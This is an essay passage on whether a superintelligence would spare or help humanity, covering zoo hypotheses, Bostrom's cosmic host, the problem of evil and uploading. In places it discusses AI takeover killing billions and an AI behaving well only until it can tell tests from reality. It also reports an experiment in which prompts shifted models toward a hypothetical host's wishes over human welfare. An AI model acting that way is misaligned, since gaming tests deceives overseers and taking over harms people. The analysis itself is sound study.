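A superintelligence that has expanded, or could, might choose to leave inhabited planets alone. In 1973, the astronomer John Ball suggested that advanced civilizations might keep Earth as a kind of zoo and watch it without letting us know. One motive could be curiosity, because once somebody has told a young civilization the answers, nobody can find out what it would have discovered by itself.

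Baum and colleagues compare the zoo hypothesis to the "prime directive" in *Star Trek*, which forbids interference with primitive cultures. The keepers could reveal themselves at any time, but they may be waiting for a milestone, such as deliberate broadcasts to the stars, travel at the speed of light, sustainable development or international unity. People have been sending deliberate messages for at least 25 years, so keepers waiting for one have had time to reply if they had a lookout within about 12 light years. We have not reached the other milestones, so the silence is not yet evidence against keepers waiting for those.

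### Whether many civilizations could keep one rule

Hart's requirement applies here too, because a zoo lasts only while every civilization that could reach it obeys the rule against interfering. Thomas Hair and Duncan Forgan have each analysed whether many civilizations could all keep such a rule. The first civilization can impose its rule on all the others if it spreads through the Galaxy before the second appears, so much depends on how long it has to itself.

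Suppose N civilizations arise at random moments over T years. The chance that the first arises at least t years before the second is (1 − t/T)ᴺ. In the table, T is five billion years and t is one of the two crossing times given earlier, Hart's 650,000 years or Tipler's 300 million.

| Number of civilizations | First can cross the Galaxy in time, at Hart's speed | At Tipler's speed |
|---|---|---|
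| 10 | 99.9% | 54% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 88% | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 27% | Practically zero |

A single rule is easiest to maintain when civilizations are few and travel is fast, but then the scarcity of civilizations largely explains the silence without the zoo hypothesis. If there are many civilizations, several early ones would probably each set the rules in their own region, and the hypothesis would require Earth to lie in a region whose rulers prefer to hide.

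In 2001, the science-fiction writer Stephen Baxter proposed a more extreme variant, the planetarium hypothesis, which holds that the empty sky is an artificial display. Voyager 1 is now almost a light-day from Earth and still sending data, so any physical screen would have to be farther away, or the builders would have to fake the spacecraft's signals as well. The hypothesis also undermines the puzzle it is meant to solve. We expected other civilizations because the Galaxy looks old and full of stars, but if the sky is a display, we have no reason to trust that appearance.

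Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in 2024 that either extraterrestrial civilizations are deliberately leaving us alone, as the zoo hypothesis holds, or there are none. This is similar to the choice between a superintelligence that holds back and one that doesn't exist, and it leaves out some of the same possibilities, such as small, quiet probes that take no interest in us.

### What it would cost to spare Earth

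People who hope that a superintelligence would leave us alone often point out how little it would lose. The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is the area of Earth's disk divided by the area of a sphere as large as Earth's orbit:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and orbits about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth's share and keep the rest.

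Keeping people alive would take even less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output.

To spare humanity, the swarm's owner would have to leave the gap and also point the swarm's radiators away from Earth, because the swarm gives off the energy it captures as heat. If the swarm lay inside Earth's orbit and radiated equally in all directions, that heat would bring Earth about as much energy as sunlight does now. The heat and the sunlight coming through the gap would together give Earth about twice the energy it receives now and make it roughly 50 °C hotter. Pointing the radiators away might double what the owner gives up to spare us, but the total would still be tiny.

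The figure also assumes that the mind wants only the Sun's light. *On Eating the Sun*, a post from January 2025, treats the Sun's mass as more valuable, since the energy in matter limits how much computing the mind can do. Fusion turns so little of the Sun's mass into light that a mind able to use all of it would give up nearly all of the Sun's energy by leaving it to burn for us. But the mind could take the Sun apart and still light Earth with a lamp. If the lamp turned matter completely into light, it could match present sunlight for five billion years using about 1.5 parts in ten trillion of the Sun's mass.

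Earth's material may matter more, because the planet contains about half the rock and metal in the four inner planets. Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm needed only half of Mercury, though, so a superintelligence could build one without touching Earth. But Earth's matter would be the closest available to a superintelligence made here, so sparing Earth might slow its start.

### Whether a small price is small enough

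Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks we can't conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight just because Earth receives only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he observes that the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to. Yudkowsky is answering people who rely on the size of the solar system alone, and he is right to reject their argument, because a mind that doesn't care about us gains nothing by letting that sunlight through.

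Some people argue that we could trade with a superintelligence for sunlight, because trade benefits even a country that is worse at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades them for Sylvania's hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45, although Freedonia is faster at making both. But the example assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and people. If Freedonia could take the land and make more with it than it gained from trade, the benefits of trade would give it no reason to hold back. Cars put horses in this position, since an owner could still get some work out of a horse, but not always enough to pay for its hay.

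So humanity's fate depends on whether a superintelligence would care about us at all. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks it might well care a little, as he argued in comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a 2023 post by Nate Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's view. Christiano observes that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that could never repay or threaten them. People kill cows when it serves some purpose, but not for arbitrarily small gains.

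Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. For example, our ancestors traded favours, lived among relatives and used empathy to predict one another. A machine would share none of that history. Christiano counters that if ten unrelated things each made humans somewhat kinder, kindness has many possible sources, and other minds will probably have some of their own. AI systems, for instance, learn by imitating people, and their training rewards them for treating people well. He accepts that long training in situations where kindness is a handicap would eventually remove it.

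Soares restated the argument in numbers to check that he had understood it. Humans are the only case we have seen, and they turned out slightly kind, so we might start with a 50 percent chance that the next kind of mind will be slightly kind too. The peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent.

Soares objected that there are many ways to care about what somebody wants, and that most would not do us much good. A mind might grant our wishes literally and let us ruin ourselves, and a baby whose wishes it satisfied might never grow up. Christiano answered that someone who wants to help, and learns that the beneficiaries regard the help as no better than murder, will normally try something else. By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it a little more likely that an unfriendly AI would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

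Another commenter raised a problem that I find harder to dismiss. He would spend a large part of his own money to end factory farming, but he wouldn't mind a future without chickens. Someone can care about a species' welfare without caring whether it continues to exist. A superintelligence with that attitude might treat us gently and then let us die out, or replace us with something it liked better.

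An AI that is slightly kind to humans could also be slightly cruel to them. One commenter asked why a mind that spends a trillionth of its resources on respecting weaker creatures wouldn't spend another trillionth on enjoying their suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about us in ways we would hate. He disputed only the claim that it would care so little about us that it would use us for our atoms. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

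If a superintelligence had some motive to spare humanity, even a weak one might be enough, because sparing us would take so little of its resources. A mind that controlled the Sun could supply Earth's sunlight twice over with a billionth of the Sun's output. A trillionth would not be enough for that, but it could feed everyone hundreds of times over in some smaller shelter. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky can say how likely such a motive is, and a later forum post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, describes the dispute as unresolved.

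### Why sparing us does not mean hiding from us

This dispute is about whether we would survive, and the answer does little to explain why we see no sign of a superintelligence. If one had wrapped the Sun in collectors and left a gap for Earth, we would see the collectors. To stay hidden, it would have to leave alone nearly all the light of every star we could check, not just the sunlight that reaches Earth.

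Even if the five million stars in the Hephaistos search average only a tenth of the Sun's brightness, a mind that left them all alone would give up about a thousand trillion times as much energy as falls on Earth. They are only about 0.005 percent of the stars in the Galaxy, so a mind with the whole Galaxy to use could do without them. But a slightly kind mind might give up only a billionth of the Galaxy, which is 50,000 times less. It would therefore spare us while visibly using other stars.

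A superintelligence with small ambitions might never have built anything we could see, so it could stay out of sight without giving anything up. One with large ambitions would need a much stronger motive to leave no visible sign of itself, and that motive would have to favour concealment specifically. Curiosity about how a civilization develops undisturbed could be such a motive, if it were strong enough.

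### Rules among distant minds

Other minds might also give a superintelligence a reason to leave humanity alone. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for any beings whose preferences or agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligences, gods or the people running a simulation.

He thinks a cosmic host probably exists because it could exist in several independent ways. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. An infinite or immense universe would probably contain a host somewhere, and some theories in physics imply a vast number of other universes. Many religions teach that there is a powerful god. Humanity may even create a member of the host. If three of these possibilities were independent and each had a 40 percent chance of being true, the chance that at least one was true would be 78 percent.

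A host that exists somewhere may be unable to act on Earth. Only a simulator or a god would be certain to have access. Bostrom accepts that if intelligence is sparse, some regions may be beyond the reach of every member of the host, and he considers it far from certain that the observable universe contains anybody else. Even a simulator might have to stay out because interference would spoil the purpose of the simulation. He compares this to parents who want their child to take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee it, but they don't, because they respect the child's freedom to choose.

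Bostrom also describes how a host might influence a region it can't reach. Suppose a young superintelligence near Earth wants theorems proved, wherever in the universe that happens. A far older mind, too distant ever to exchange a signal with it, wants inhabited planets left alone. If the older mind predicts that young superintelligences will spare inhabited planets, it spends some of its resources on proving theorems. The young one can work this out, so it has a reason to spare Earth. This requires each to predict the other well and to care about places it will never see.

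Shared rules could arise in other ways. Advanced minds might come to want the same things as they learned more. Bostrom suggests that AIs that depart from their makers' intentions might nearly all do so in the same direction. Minds that remained in conflict might still prefer an arbitrator, as two countries at war may both wish that someone strong enough would make them stop.

He thinks that if such rules exist, we and any superintelligence we build have reason to respect them. One reason is prudence, since those who made the rules may be able to reward or punish us. He also gives moral reasons. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who all want the window open, you should probably leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. And if morality is a matter of fact, minds that surpass us in every other field of knowledge probably know more about it than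 we do.

This argument depends on five assumptions. The minds must reason alike enough to predict one another, and they must be able to coordinate without talking. They must have lasting preferences about distant places, those preferences must give others a reason to obey, and a newcomer must be able to discover them. If each assumption had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, there would be only a 33 percent chance that all five were true. The moral reasons are weaker still if a single power dominates, because a rule that everyone follows out of fear is closer to a command than to a shared norm.

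Even if the rules exist, we don't know that they protect planets like ours. Bostrom tries to work out only one of the host's preferences in detail. He suggests that the host may want us to build a superintelligence, since that would give it a capable partner in our region. It would then dislike any delay that made it much more likely that we never build one. This preference makes most sense for a host that can't get here, because one that could might send its own superintelligence, so it does little to explain why a superintelligence already within reach would stay quiet.

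### What language models make of the idea

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to understand such rules better than humans do and perhaps to be more willing to follow them. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a forum post from March 2026, tests how current AI models respond to the idea. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, a theory of how distant minds that reason alike could cooperate without contact.

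The experiment began with a list of 37 principles for a well-behaved AI. According to the project page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, six AI delegates represented different outlooks, including Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and the cosmic host. They proposed amendments, and a model combined the amendments into documents that expressed either 10 or 90 percent confidence in a cosmic host. Other models then read a document and answered 30 moral dilemmas, choosing between human welfare, reducing suffering and the presumed wishes of the host.

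Without a document, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host in 18 percent of its answers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models did so in 11 percent or fewer. The 90 percent document raised Gemini's share to 35 percent, and the 10 percent document lowered it to about 3 percent. The 90 percent document changed the share for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by only three points.

Gemini moved even further, by 25 points, after reading a document with a request to choose as if it were setting a policy for every mind that reasons in the same way. The document never mentioned aliens or simulations, which suggests that Gemini was responding partly to the reasoning and not just to the science-fiction setting. In a separate debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy that was supposed to be more sympathetic to the host gave in after just over 20 turns.

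These results are weak evidence about present models and almost none about a superintelligence. A change of 17 points is about five of the 30 dilemmas, and most tests were run only three times. Language models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and myth, so the tests may mainly have measured how one model reacts to another's stories. The documents were used only as prompts, and training a model on them might have a different effect. When Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with version 3.1, the shift under the 90 percent document fell from 17 points to 12, and the new version was less inclined towards the host to begin with. A change of that size between two versions suggests these attitudes come from training, not from anything intelligent minds are bound to discover.

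### Behaving well in case somebody is judging

Some people have argued that the possibility of an older mind should restrain even an AI with no kindness. *The Alpha Omega Theorem* is a post that warns future AIs of an older benevolent superintelligence, which it calls Alpha Omega. It calls the new AI Beta Omega. The weak form of the theorem says that Alpha might exist, and the strong form says that it more likely exists than not. In either case, the post argues, Beta can't win against Alpha, so it should adopt Alpha's goals and treat humans well.

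The weak form claims so little that it is almost impossible to deny. The strong form requires Alpha to be benevolent, and the evidence for this is that Alpha could have removed humanity but has let us live. A commenter objected that if everything that exists must suit Alpha, then Alpha wants humans to be miserable as well as alive, and Beta should do nothing about either. The author answered that human life has been improving, which suggests that Alpha prefers improvement. Another commenter pointed out that an AI that wanted suffering could cause a great deal of it before Alpha arrived, and might think this worth any punishment.

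A reader suggested another version, in which the new AI might suspect that it is in a simulation designed to test how it treats its creators. It would only have to give this a small probability to decide to leave us alone, because it would lose so little by doing so. The same reader thought an AI that wanted only paperclips might spend 1 percent of its resources on human goals, just in case.

The reader pointed to a similar idea that Bostrom considered in a 2014 paper. In what he called a "Hail Mary" approach to making AI safe, a hypothetical alien superintelligence is the judge.

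A simple calculation shows both why the low price of sparing us helps and where the argument fails. Let p be the probability that a judge will reward the AI for sparing humanity, and q the probability that a judge will reward it for doing the opposite. Let V be the value of the reward and c the cost of sparing us. A purely self-interested AI should spare us if

(p − q)V > c.

Suppose the reward is worth as much as the Sun's entire output, so that c/V is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If p is one in a million and q is half that, p − q is about 1,100 times c/V, and the AI should leave us alone. If q is even slightly larger than p, it should not. The conclusion therefore depends on which choice the unknown simulators are more likely to reward. Readers of the post easily thought of simulators who would favor the other choice. They might want an AI that is not swayed by pleas for mercy, or they might be studying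 the humans and have no interest in the AI.

An AI built on Earth has some reason to think that p is larger. Its developers put AI systems in artificial situations to see how they behave, and they want to stay alive, so the AI knows what the judge it has most reason to expect would want. This might make a new AI behave well, but only until it could tell a test from the real world. A superintelligence from another star would not have this reason to think that its judge cared about humans.

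How much an AI would give up for safety also depends on its goals. Bostrom observes that most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100 galaxies. An AI with similar preferences would give up a good deal to avoid a small risk of losing everything. An AI that valued each extra galaxy as much as the last would take any gamble that even slightly raised its expected number of galaxies.

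A 2025 version of the argument adds the lack of any visible sign of alien civilizations as evidence. Humans took only about a century to get from the first computers to serious thought about superintelligence, so in 13.8 billion years other civilizations must have reached that point before us. We see no sign that any of them expanded, so on this view aggressive expansion must be a losing strategy. Because light takes so long to arrive, a new AI can also never be sure that no older intelligence is watching. It should therefore stay small, cooperate and protect the humans around it.

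The first step again assumes that others came before us. If none arose within reach, a new AI can't learn from the empty sky whether expansion would succeed, and the lack of nearby rivals gives it a reason to expand. The AI could never rule out a watcher, but this shows only that p is above zero, and q is above zero too.

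## The argument from unrelieved suffering against a benevolent superintelligence

A mind that is only slightly kind might leave humanity alone and think it had done enough. A benevolent superintelligence would want to help, and plenty of minds on Earth need help. Malaria alone kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. In steps, the argument is:

1. A benevolent superintelligence able to act on Earth could prevent a great deal of suffering at little cost.
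2. It would do so unless it had a sufficient reason not to.
3. The suffering continues.
4. So either no benevolent superintelligence is able to act on Earth, or one is and has a sufficient reason to permit the suffering.

Even simple help could prevent a lot of suffering. Cholera kills mainly by dehydration, and a drink of clean water, sugar and salt saves most patients. Doctors established this only in the 1960s, and the treatment has since saved tens of millions of lives. A superintelligence able to send one sentence to Earth could have passed on the recipe centuries earlier.

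### From an omnipotent God to a finite mind

This argument resembles the problem of evil in the philosophy of religion. Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, gave the problem's logical form: God is omnipotent, God is wholly good, and yet evil exists. These three claims contradict one another only if we add that anything good removes as much evil as it can, and that an omnipotent being can do anything. Mackie accepted that anyone who gives up one of these claims escapes the problem, for example by saying that God is not quite omnipotent.

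A superintelligence is not omnipotent, so the contradiction does not arise. *The Alpha Omega Theorem* counts this as an advantage, arguing that the older mind it describes avoids the problem of evil because it has to be stronger than any newcomer but not all-powerful.

In 1979, the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire started by lightning and lies in agony for five days before it dies. He argued that an omnipotent, all-knowing being could apparently have prevented this without losing some greater good or allowing something just as bad, and that a wholly good being would have done so. He concluded that there is probably no being with all three qualities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* distinguishes such arguments, which try to show that God is unlikely to exist, from logical ones, which try to show that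 God cannot exist.

Rowe's argument still works against a finite mind, because even a ranger with a rifle could have spared the fawn most of its five days of suffering.

Mackie argued that God could not be excused for using suffering as a means to some good, because an omnipotent being would not be bound by the causal laws that make painful means necessary. A superintelligence is bound by those laws, so it might sometimes have to hurt people to help them, as surgeons did before anaesthetics. But this excuse gets weaker as the superintelligence gets more capable, and it applies only if the superintelligence is actually helping someone.

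### How far away is far enough

A finite mind may also be too far away to help us. In the model by Hanson and colleagues, expanding civilizations already control nearly half the universe, but none has reached us yet. If some of those civilizations have benevolent superintelligences, they may have ended suffering in millions of galaxies while being unable to help us, so the persistence of malaria on Earth is not evidence against their existence.

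We can calculate how close a mind must be to have responded by now. News from Earth takes d years to reach a mind d light years away, and help travelling at speed v takes another d × c/v years to get here. If the suffering began t years ago, help could have arrived only from within

d = t / (1 + c/v).

| What the mind responds to | Began, years ago | Greatest distance if help travels at almost light speed | At half light speed | At a tenth of light speed |
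|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio broadcasts | 100 | 50 light years | 33 | 9 |
| The first humans | 200,000 | 100,000 light years | 67,000 | 18,000 |
| Animals with brains | 500 million | 250 million light years | 167 million | 45 million |

These figures ignore the expansion of the universe and generously assume that the mind's telescopes detect everything. Even so, no mind in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, could have seen a human suffer and got help here by now.

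A mind that expected suffering elsewhere could act before detecting any. In *The Omission Theodicy*, Cutter and Swenson (2025) imagine an alien species that feels little or no pain and discovers in the laboratory what pain is. Some of its members realize that life on other planets may have evolved to suffer. They propose to visit habitable worlds and steer evolution there, leaving volunteers or advanced AI behind to keep watch. Others call the idea far-fetched, too expensive or wrong in principle, and nobody goes. In this scenario, Earth was close enough that the aliens would have had a very good chance of preventing the suffering here.

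Cutter and Swenson suggest that God may permit natural suffering because he left its prevention to free creatures, who culpably failed. Whether or not the theology is right, their story shows that not knowing about Earth is a poor excuse for a mind that had good reason to think places like Earth might exist. Distance fully excuses a mind only if probes it sent as early as possible could not have reached Earth by now. The argument from suffering concerns only minds able to act here, so it does not apply to a mind that far away.

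### Respect for autonomy

Several defences try to excuse a benevolent superintelligence that could act here but doesn't. To work, a defence has to cover infant disease and animal suffering, which the victims did not choose. It should also be consistent with its supporters' other beliefs. Many people who hope for a benevolent superintelligence expect one built by humans to cure diseases, so they can't consistently defend an older one's inaction with a principle that would forbid those cures.

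One defence is that a benevolent mind would let people run their own lives. This might explain why no superintelligence has stopped wars or taken away cigarettes. It does not explain infant disease, because a baby with malaria has made no decision that a cure would override, and its parents almost always want the cure. It does not explain the fawn's suffering either, because, as Rowe (2006) notes in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, nobody credits fawns with free will.

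Respect for autonomy is usually a reason to ask before helping, not to withhold help. A doctor respects patients' autonomy by offering treatment and accepting a refusal. By this standard, a human-built AI may cure anyone who asks, but an older superintelligence that could hear people begging for help should have offered it too.

*The Alpha Omega Theorem* suggests that people who knew a higher power existed would become dependent on it. That is a reason for a superintelligence to help discreetly. For example, a mosquito that could no longer carry malaria would save hundreds of thousands of lives a year, and people would probably attribute the change to a lucky mutation.

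### Growth through hardship

The theologian John Hick argued in 1966 that people can become good only in a world that contains hardship, because nobody could be brave without danger or compassionate without somebody to pity. Mackie had already considered a version of this argument. He called pain and misery first-order evils, and the virtues that depend on them second-order goods. He replied that there are also second-order evils, such as cruelty, callousness and cowardice, and that a good God should want to eliminate those just as much.

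Infants who die of malaria do not grow through it. Their parents might, but a benevolent mind would hardly kill a child to improve its parents. Hick believed that growth could continue after death, but a superintelligence could offer that only if it were secretly preserving the dead, and there is no evidence of this. The defence is even weaker for animals, which suffered for hundreds of millions of years before anyone existed to learn from their suffering.

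Cutter and Swenson add that suffering does not look arranged for our benefit. A well-designed video game matches its challenges to the player's level, but grief overwhelms some people and never reaches others who could have coped. They compare three governments. Under a just government, suffering falls mainly on criminals, and under a malicious one, mainly on the disloyal. Under a negligent one, it depends on where people happen to live and which genes they have. Earth looks most like the third, but it would look the same with no government at all. The pattern therefore counts against a mind that imposes hardship for a purpose, but doesn't favour a negligent mind over none.

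The amount of hardship is also a problem for the defence that people need it to become good. Before modern medicine, about half of all children died before adulthood, and now about 4 percent do. A benevolent mind had no reason to allow the old level of loss unless people needed it, and in that case doctors have done great harm by reducing it. Anyone who accepts the strongest form of this defence should want hospitals to close and a human-built AI to leave the remaining diseases alone.

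### Non-interference as a policy

A benevolent mind might follow a general rule against interfering, like the keepers in the zoo hypothesis. It might have learned that well-meant interventions usually go wrong, and that a strict rule does less harm than judging each case. Unlike explanations based on autonomy or growth, this one automatically covers the suffering of infants and animals.

It also gets some support from the way humans treat wild animals. A commenter on *Living in the shadow of superintelligence* noted that even animal rights groups rarely defend a gazelle's right not to be eaten, though the gazelle would surely consider that right fundamental. So people who care about animals often leave wild ones to suffer.

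But people mostly leave predation alone because they don't know how to stop it without wrecking the ecosystem. A superintelligence could do better. Cutter and Swenson suggest that a competent guardian might give prey genes that numb them when a predator strikes, or give the fawn an urge to leave the forest before the fire starts. A mind that can predict the effects of an intervention has less need for a rule that forbids intervening regardless of the effects.

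A rule against outside interference would not stop a human-built AI from curing human diseases, since humans would be using their own technology. This is an advantage over the growth defence. But a human-built AI is as much an outsider to wild animals as an alien one is, so the rule would still forbid it from saving the fawn from the fire.

### Reasons beyond our grasp

In 1984, the philosopher Stephen Wykstra replied to Rowe that we are entitled to say suffering seems pointless only if we would probably notice any point it had. A month-old baby can't understand why its parents let a doctor hurt it, and God's reasons might be at least as far beyond us. The same could be true of a superintelligence's reasons.

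Wykstra's defence covers every case of suffering because it doesn't identify the reason for it. Critics, including Rowe, have replied that loving parents who must let a child suffer stay beside the child and comfort it, even if they can't explain why it must suffer. The fawn in Rowe's example died alone, and so do many people. Wykstra's supporters can answer that the lack of comfort may have a hidden reason too, but then the defence needs a reason for that as well as for the suffering.

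Appealing to a reason beyond human understanding also has an awkward consequence for human-built AI. If an older benevolent mind has discovered a reason why nobody should cure malaria, a benevolent superintelligence built on Earth would be clever enough to discover it too, and would presumably then refuse to cure malaria. Supporters can avoid this only by claiming that the reason applies to outsiders and not to us, but if they know that much about it, they can't also say that it is beyond human understanding.

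The defence is hardest to refute when it claims only that a benevolent superintelligence has some reason we haven't thought of for not relieving suffering. There may well be such a reason, but by the rules of probability, the possibility supports the defence only to the extent that it is likely. The reason must also justify withholding almost every kind of help, since we would expect a benevolent mind that was free to cure even one disease to cure it.

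A benevolent superintelligence may already have acted by preventing plagues that we never saw. This is only a possibility, and it doesn't explain why malaria persists. People eradicated smallpox, so a much more capable mind that shares our dislike of disease should have eradicated it before we did.

### Simulators and natural suffering

The distance excuse fails completely if our world is a computer simulation. In *Natural evil*, the philosopher Barry Dainton used this possibility to defend God. Theologians often explain murder and war by human free will, which doesn't explain earthquakes and cancer. But if somebody programmed our world, earthquakes and cancer also result from choices made by the programmers, and God may have allowed those choices for the same reasons that he allows ours. David Kyle Johnson argued in 2011 that theists are committed to this solution, though he considered it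 unpalatable.

Crummett (2020) points out in *The real advantages of the simulation solution* that the programmers of a simulation need not be malicious. They may have been indifferent, or they may not have realized that we would be conscious, though they must have known there was a chance. Crummett thinks the simulation hypothesis explains the world better than an inconclusive war between angels and demons, because such a war would be unlikely to produce the precise physical conditions that life needs, whereas the programmers would have made the world they were aiming for.

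That advantage makes a benevolent simulator much harder to defend. A distant alien only fails to prevent our suffering, but a simulator causes it and has to keep supplying computing power for as long as it lasts. The simulator also has complete access to the world it is running. The online post *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis* asks whether our simulators must therefore be bad people. They must be unless they have an excuse, and they have fewer excuses than an alien would.

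One excuse for the simulators is that they can't change the program once it is running. Johnston (2023) makes a similar point about God in *How Did Evil Come into the World?*, replying to James Sterba's argument that an all-good and all-powerful being would have prevented the horrendous evils we observe. Johnston argues that the act of creation may limit what God can do afterwards. A simulator might have limited itself in the same way, but a benevolent one that understood this would not have put conscious beings in a program it could neither correct nor stop.

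A better excuse for the simulator is that we would not otherwise exist. Parents know that any child they have will suffer, and most people don't blame them for having one. But a simulator could have created a world without malaria, whereas parents can't choose a child who will never fall ill. The excuse also assumes that our lives are worth living, which is hard to believe of a baby who lives for three days in pain.

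Some or all of the apparent suffering might also never have happened. Cutter and Swenson observe that a simulation could have started recently, perhaps at the invention of gunpowder if somebody wanted to study its effect on war. In that case, hundreds of millions of years of animal pain never happened. The philosopher David Chalmers doubts this, because the best way to produce detailed records of a past may be to simulate that past. In his 2003 paper on simulations, Bostrom briefly considered the stranger idea that nobody ever suffers and all our memories of suffering are false, though he noted that nobody can take this seriously while in pain.

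Unrelieved suffering is fairly strong evidence against a benevolent simulator, but not strong evidence against simulators in general, because careless or indifferent ones could easily have made this world.

### The New God Argument

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon who is also a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should use technology to surpass their present limits, draws the opposite conclusion. Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, finds it incoherent to trust that humanity will become superhuman while doubting that superhuman minds already exist. He bases this on his New God Argument, which has three parts:

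- **Faith.** Humanity will survive and eventually become superhuman.
- **Compassion.** Superhuman minds will probably be more compassionate than we are. A mind surrounded by others of similar power does best by cooperating, and cooperation taken to its limit is indistinguishable in practice from compassion.
- **Creation.** Superhuman minds would probably create many worlds like the one they came from. Created worlds would then greatly outnumber uncreated ones, so somebody probably created ours.

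Someone who accepts all three should conclude that compassionate superhuman minds already exist and probably made our world. Cannon calls them God. His argument extends Bostrom's simulation argument to any method of making a world. It is a fair challenge to people who confidently expect their descendants to run billions of simulations of the past but assume they are living in the original.

Critics reject the creation premise. A commenter on *Living in the shadow of superintelligence*, for example, thought it highly unlikely that a superintelligence would want to create a medieval world full of suffering. The premise also conflicts with the one about compassion, because the kinder our descendants become, the less likely they are to make worlds that contain childhood cancer.

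If superhuman civilizations each made 1,000 worlds like ours, created worlds would outnumber originals by 1,000 to 1, and the chance that we live in a created world would be about 99.9 percent. But if only one civilization in 10,000 were willing to make worlds with this much suffering, and each of those made 1,000, there would be an average of one such world for every ten civilizations, and the chance that ours was created would be only about 9 percent. Any creators we did have would belong to the few civilizations willing to accept our suffering, so we could infer little about them from a high average level of compassion among all civilizations.

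The compassion premise also has a gap. Cannon derives compassion from cooperation between minds of roughly equal power. Anybody who could create our world would be far more powerful than we are, so they would gain nothing by cooperating with us. They might treat us badly even if they treat one another well.

According to Cannon, we suffer because God gave up power over the world so that people could exercise agency and learn to become like God. This combines the defences from autonomy and growth, and like them it has trouble explaining why infants and fawns suffer.

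A person can also consistently have faith in humanity's future and reject the creation premise. Some civilization has to be the first to become superhuman, and if life is extremely rare, it could easily be ours. People who expect their descendants to be compassionate also have good reason to expect them never to create a world like this one.

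## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would preserve or upload its creators

A benevolent superintelligence that acted on Earth could cure people's diseases and leave them in their bodies, or it could upload them. Uploading means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer by reproducing the workings of the brain. The choice would depend partly on what its makers meant by "benevolent".

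### Three ways to treat someone who refuses

Suppose Anna is 80 and has a failing heart. The superintelligence offers to upload her, and she refuses because she thinks the upload would be a copy and she would be dead.

A machine that serves people's present wishes would accept her answer. It would treat her heart if she agreed to that, and otherwise let her die. But people are often wrong about the facts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but doesn't give him what he wants.

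A machine designed to promote welfare would upload a person who objected if it calculated that she would be better off. Her objection would matter only because overruling her would upset her, and the machine could avoid upsetting her by acting while she slept. She would be protected only if the machine's makers had counted liberty as part of welfare and given it enough weight.

Yudkowsky proposed a third aim, coherent extrapolated volition. The superintelligence would do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. It would predict how people's wishes would develop under those conditions and act where those predicted wishes agreed.

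What this means for Anna depends on how far her wishes would have to move. Yudkowsky calls the distance short if she would readily agree after an explanation, medium if she would need long education and argument, and long if her present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Between humans, he thinks a person's disagreement after hearing the argument should be final, because people predict one another badly and like to meddle. He doesn't extend that rule to a superintelligence.

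Anna's volition would not decide the outcome either, since the machine combines everyone's. Yudkowsky first suggested that blocking an action should take less agreement than carrying one out, which would help people who refuse. Two days later, he decided that such rules should not constrain the starting design, though humanity might adopt them afterwards. He lists "everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not" among the shocking things our descendants might accept. He declined to build in a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. As a safeguard, he considers a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the machine off.

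Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives people more protection. When extrapolated wishes conflict, as they might over pizza toppings, the machine should leave people alone. A small group that strongly opposes something can also outweigh a majority that mildly favours it.

But a 2023 note on the same page shows that giving minorities this power can be dangerous. Suppose people must bargain over the future, and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. One percent of them would create a hell for everyone else. If a good future is worth 1 and hell is worth −100, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, for the other 99 percent. They would do better to give the 1 percent everything in return for a promise of no harm. A rule that protects Anna therefore has to let her veto what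 happens to her without letting others profit from threats.

Even if everyone's wiser self agreed that uploading was safe, they would not necessarily force it on Anna, just as doctors do not force treatment on patients who refuse it.

About eight billion people still have biological bodies, and there is no confirmed case of anyone being offered uploading. This is evidence against a superintelligence that could reach us and either wants to upload everyone for their own good or openly offers uploading to those who want it, but not against one that thinks uploading kills people.

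### Safety from death and the energy a mind needs

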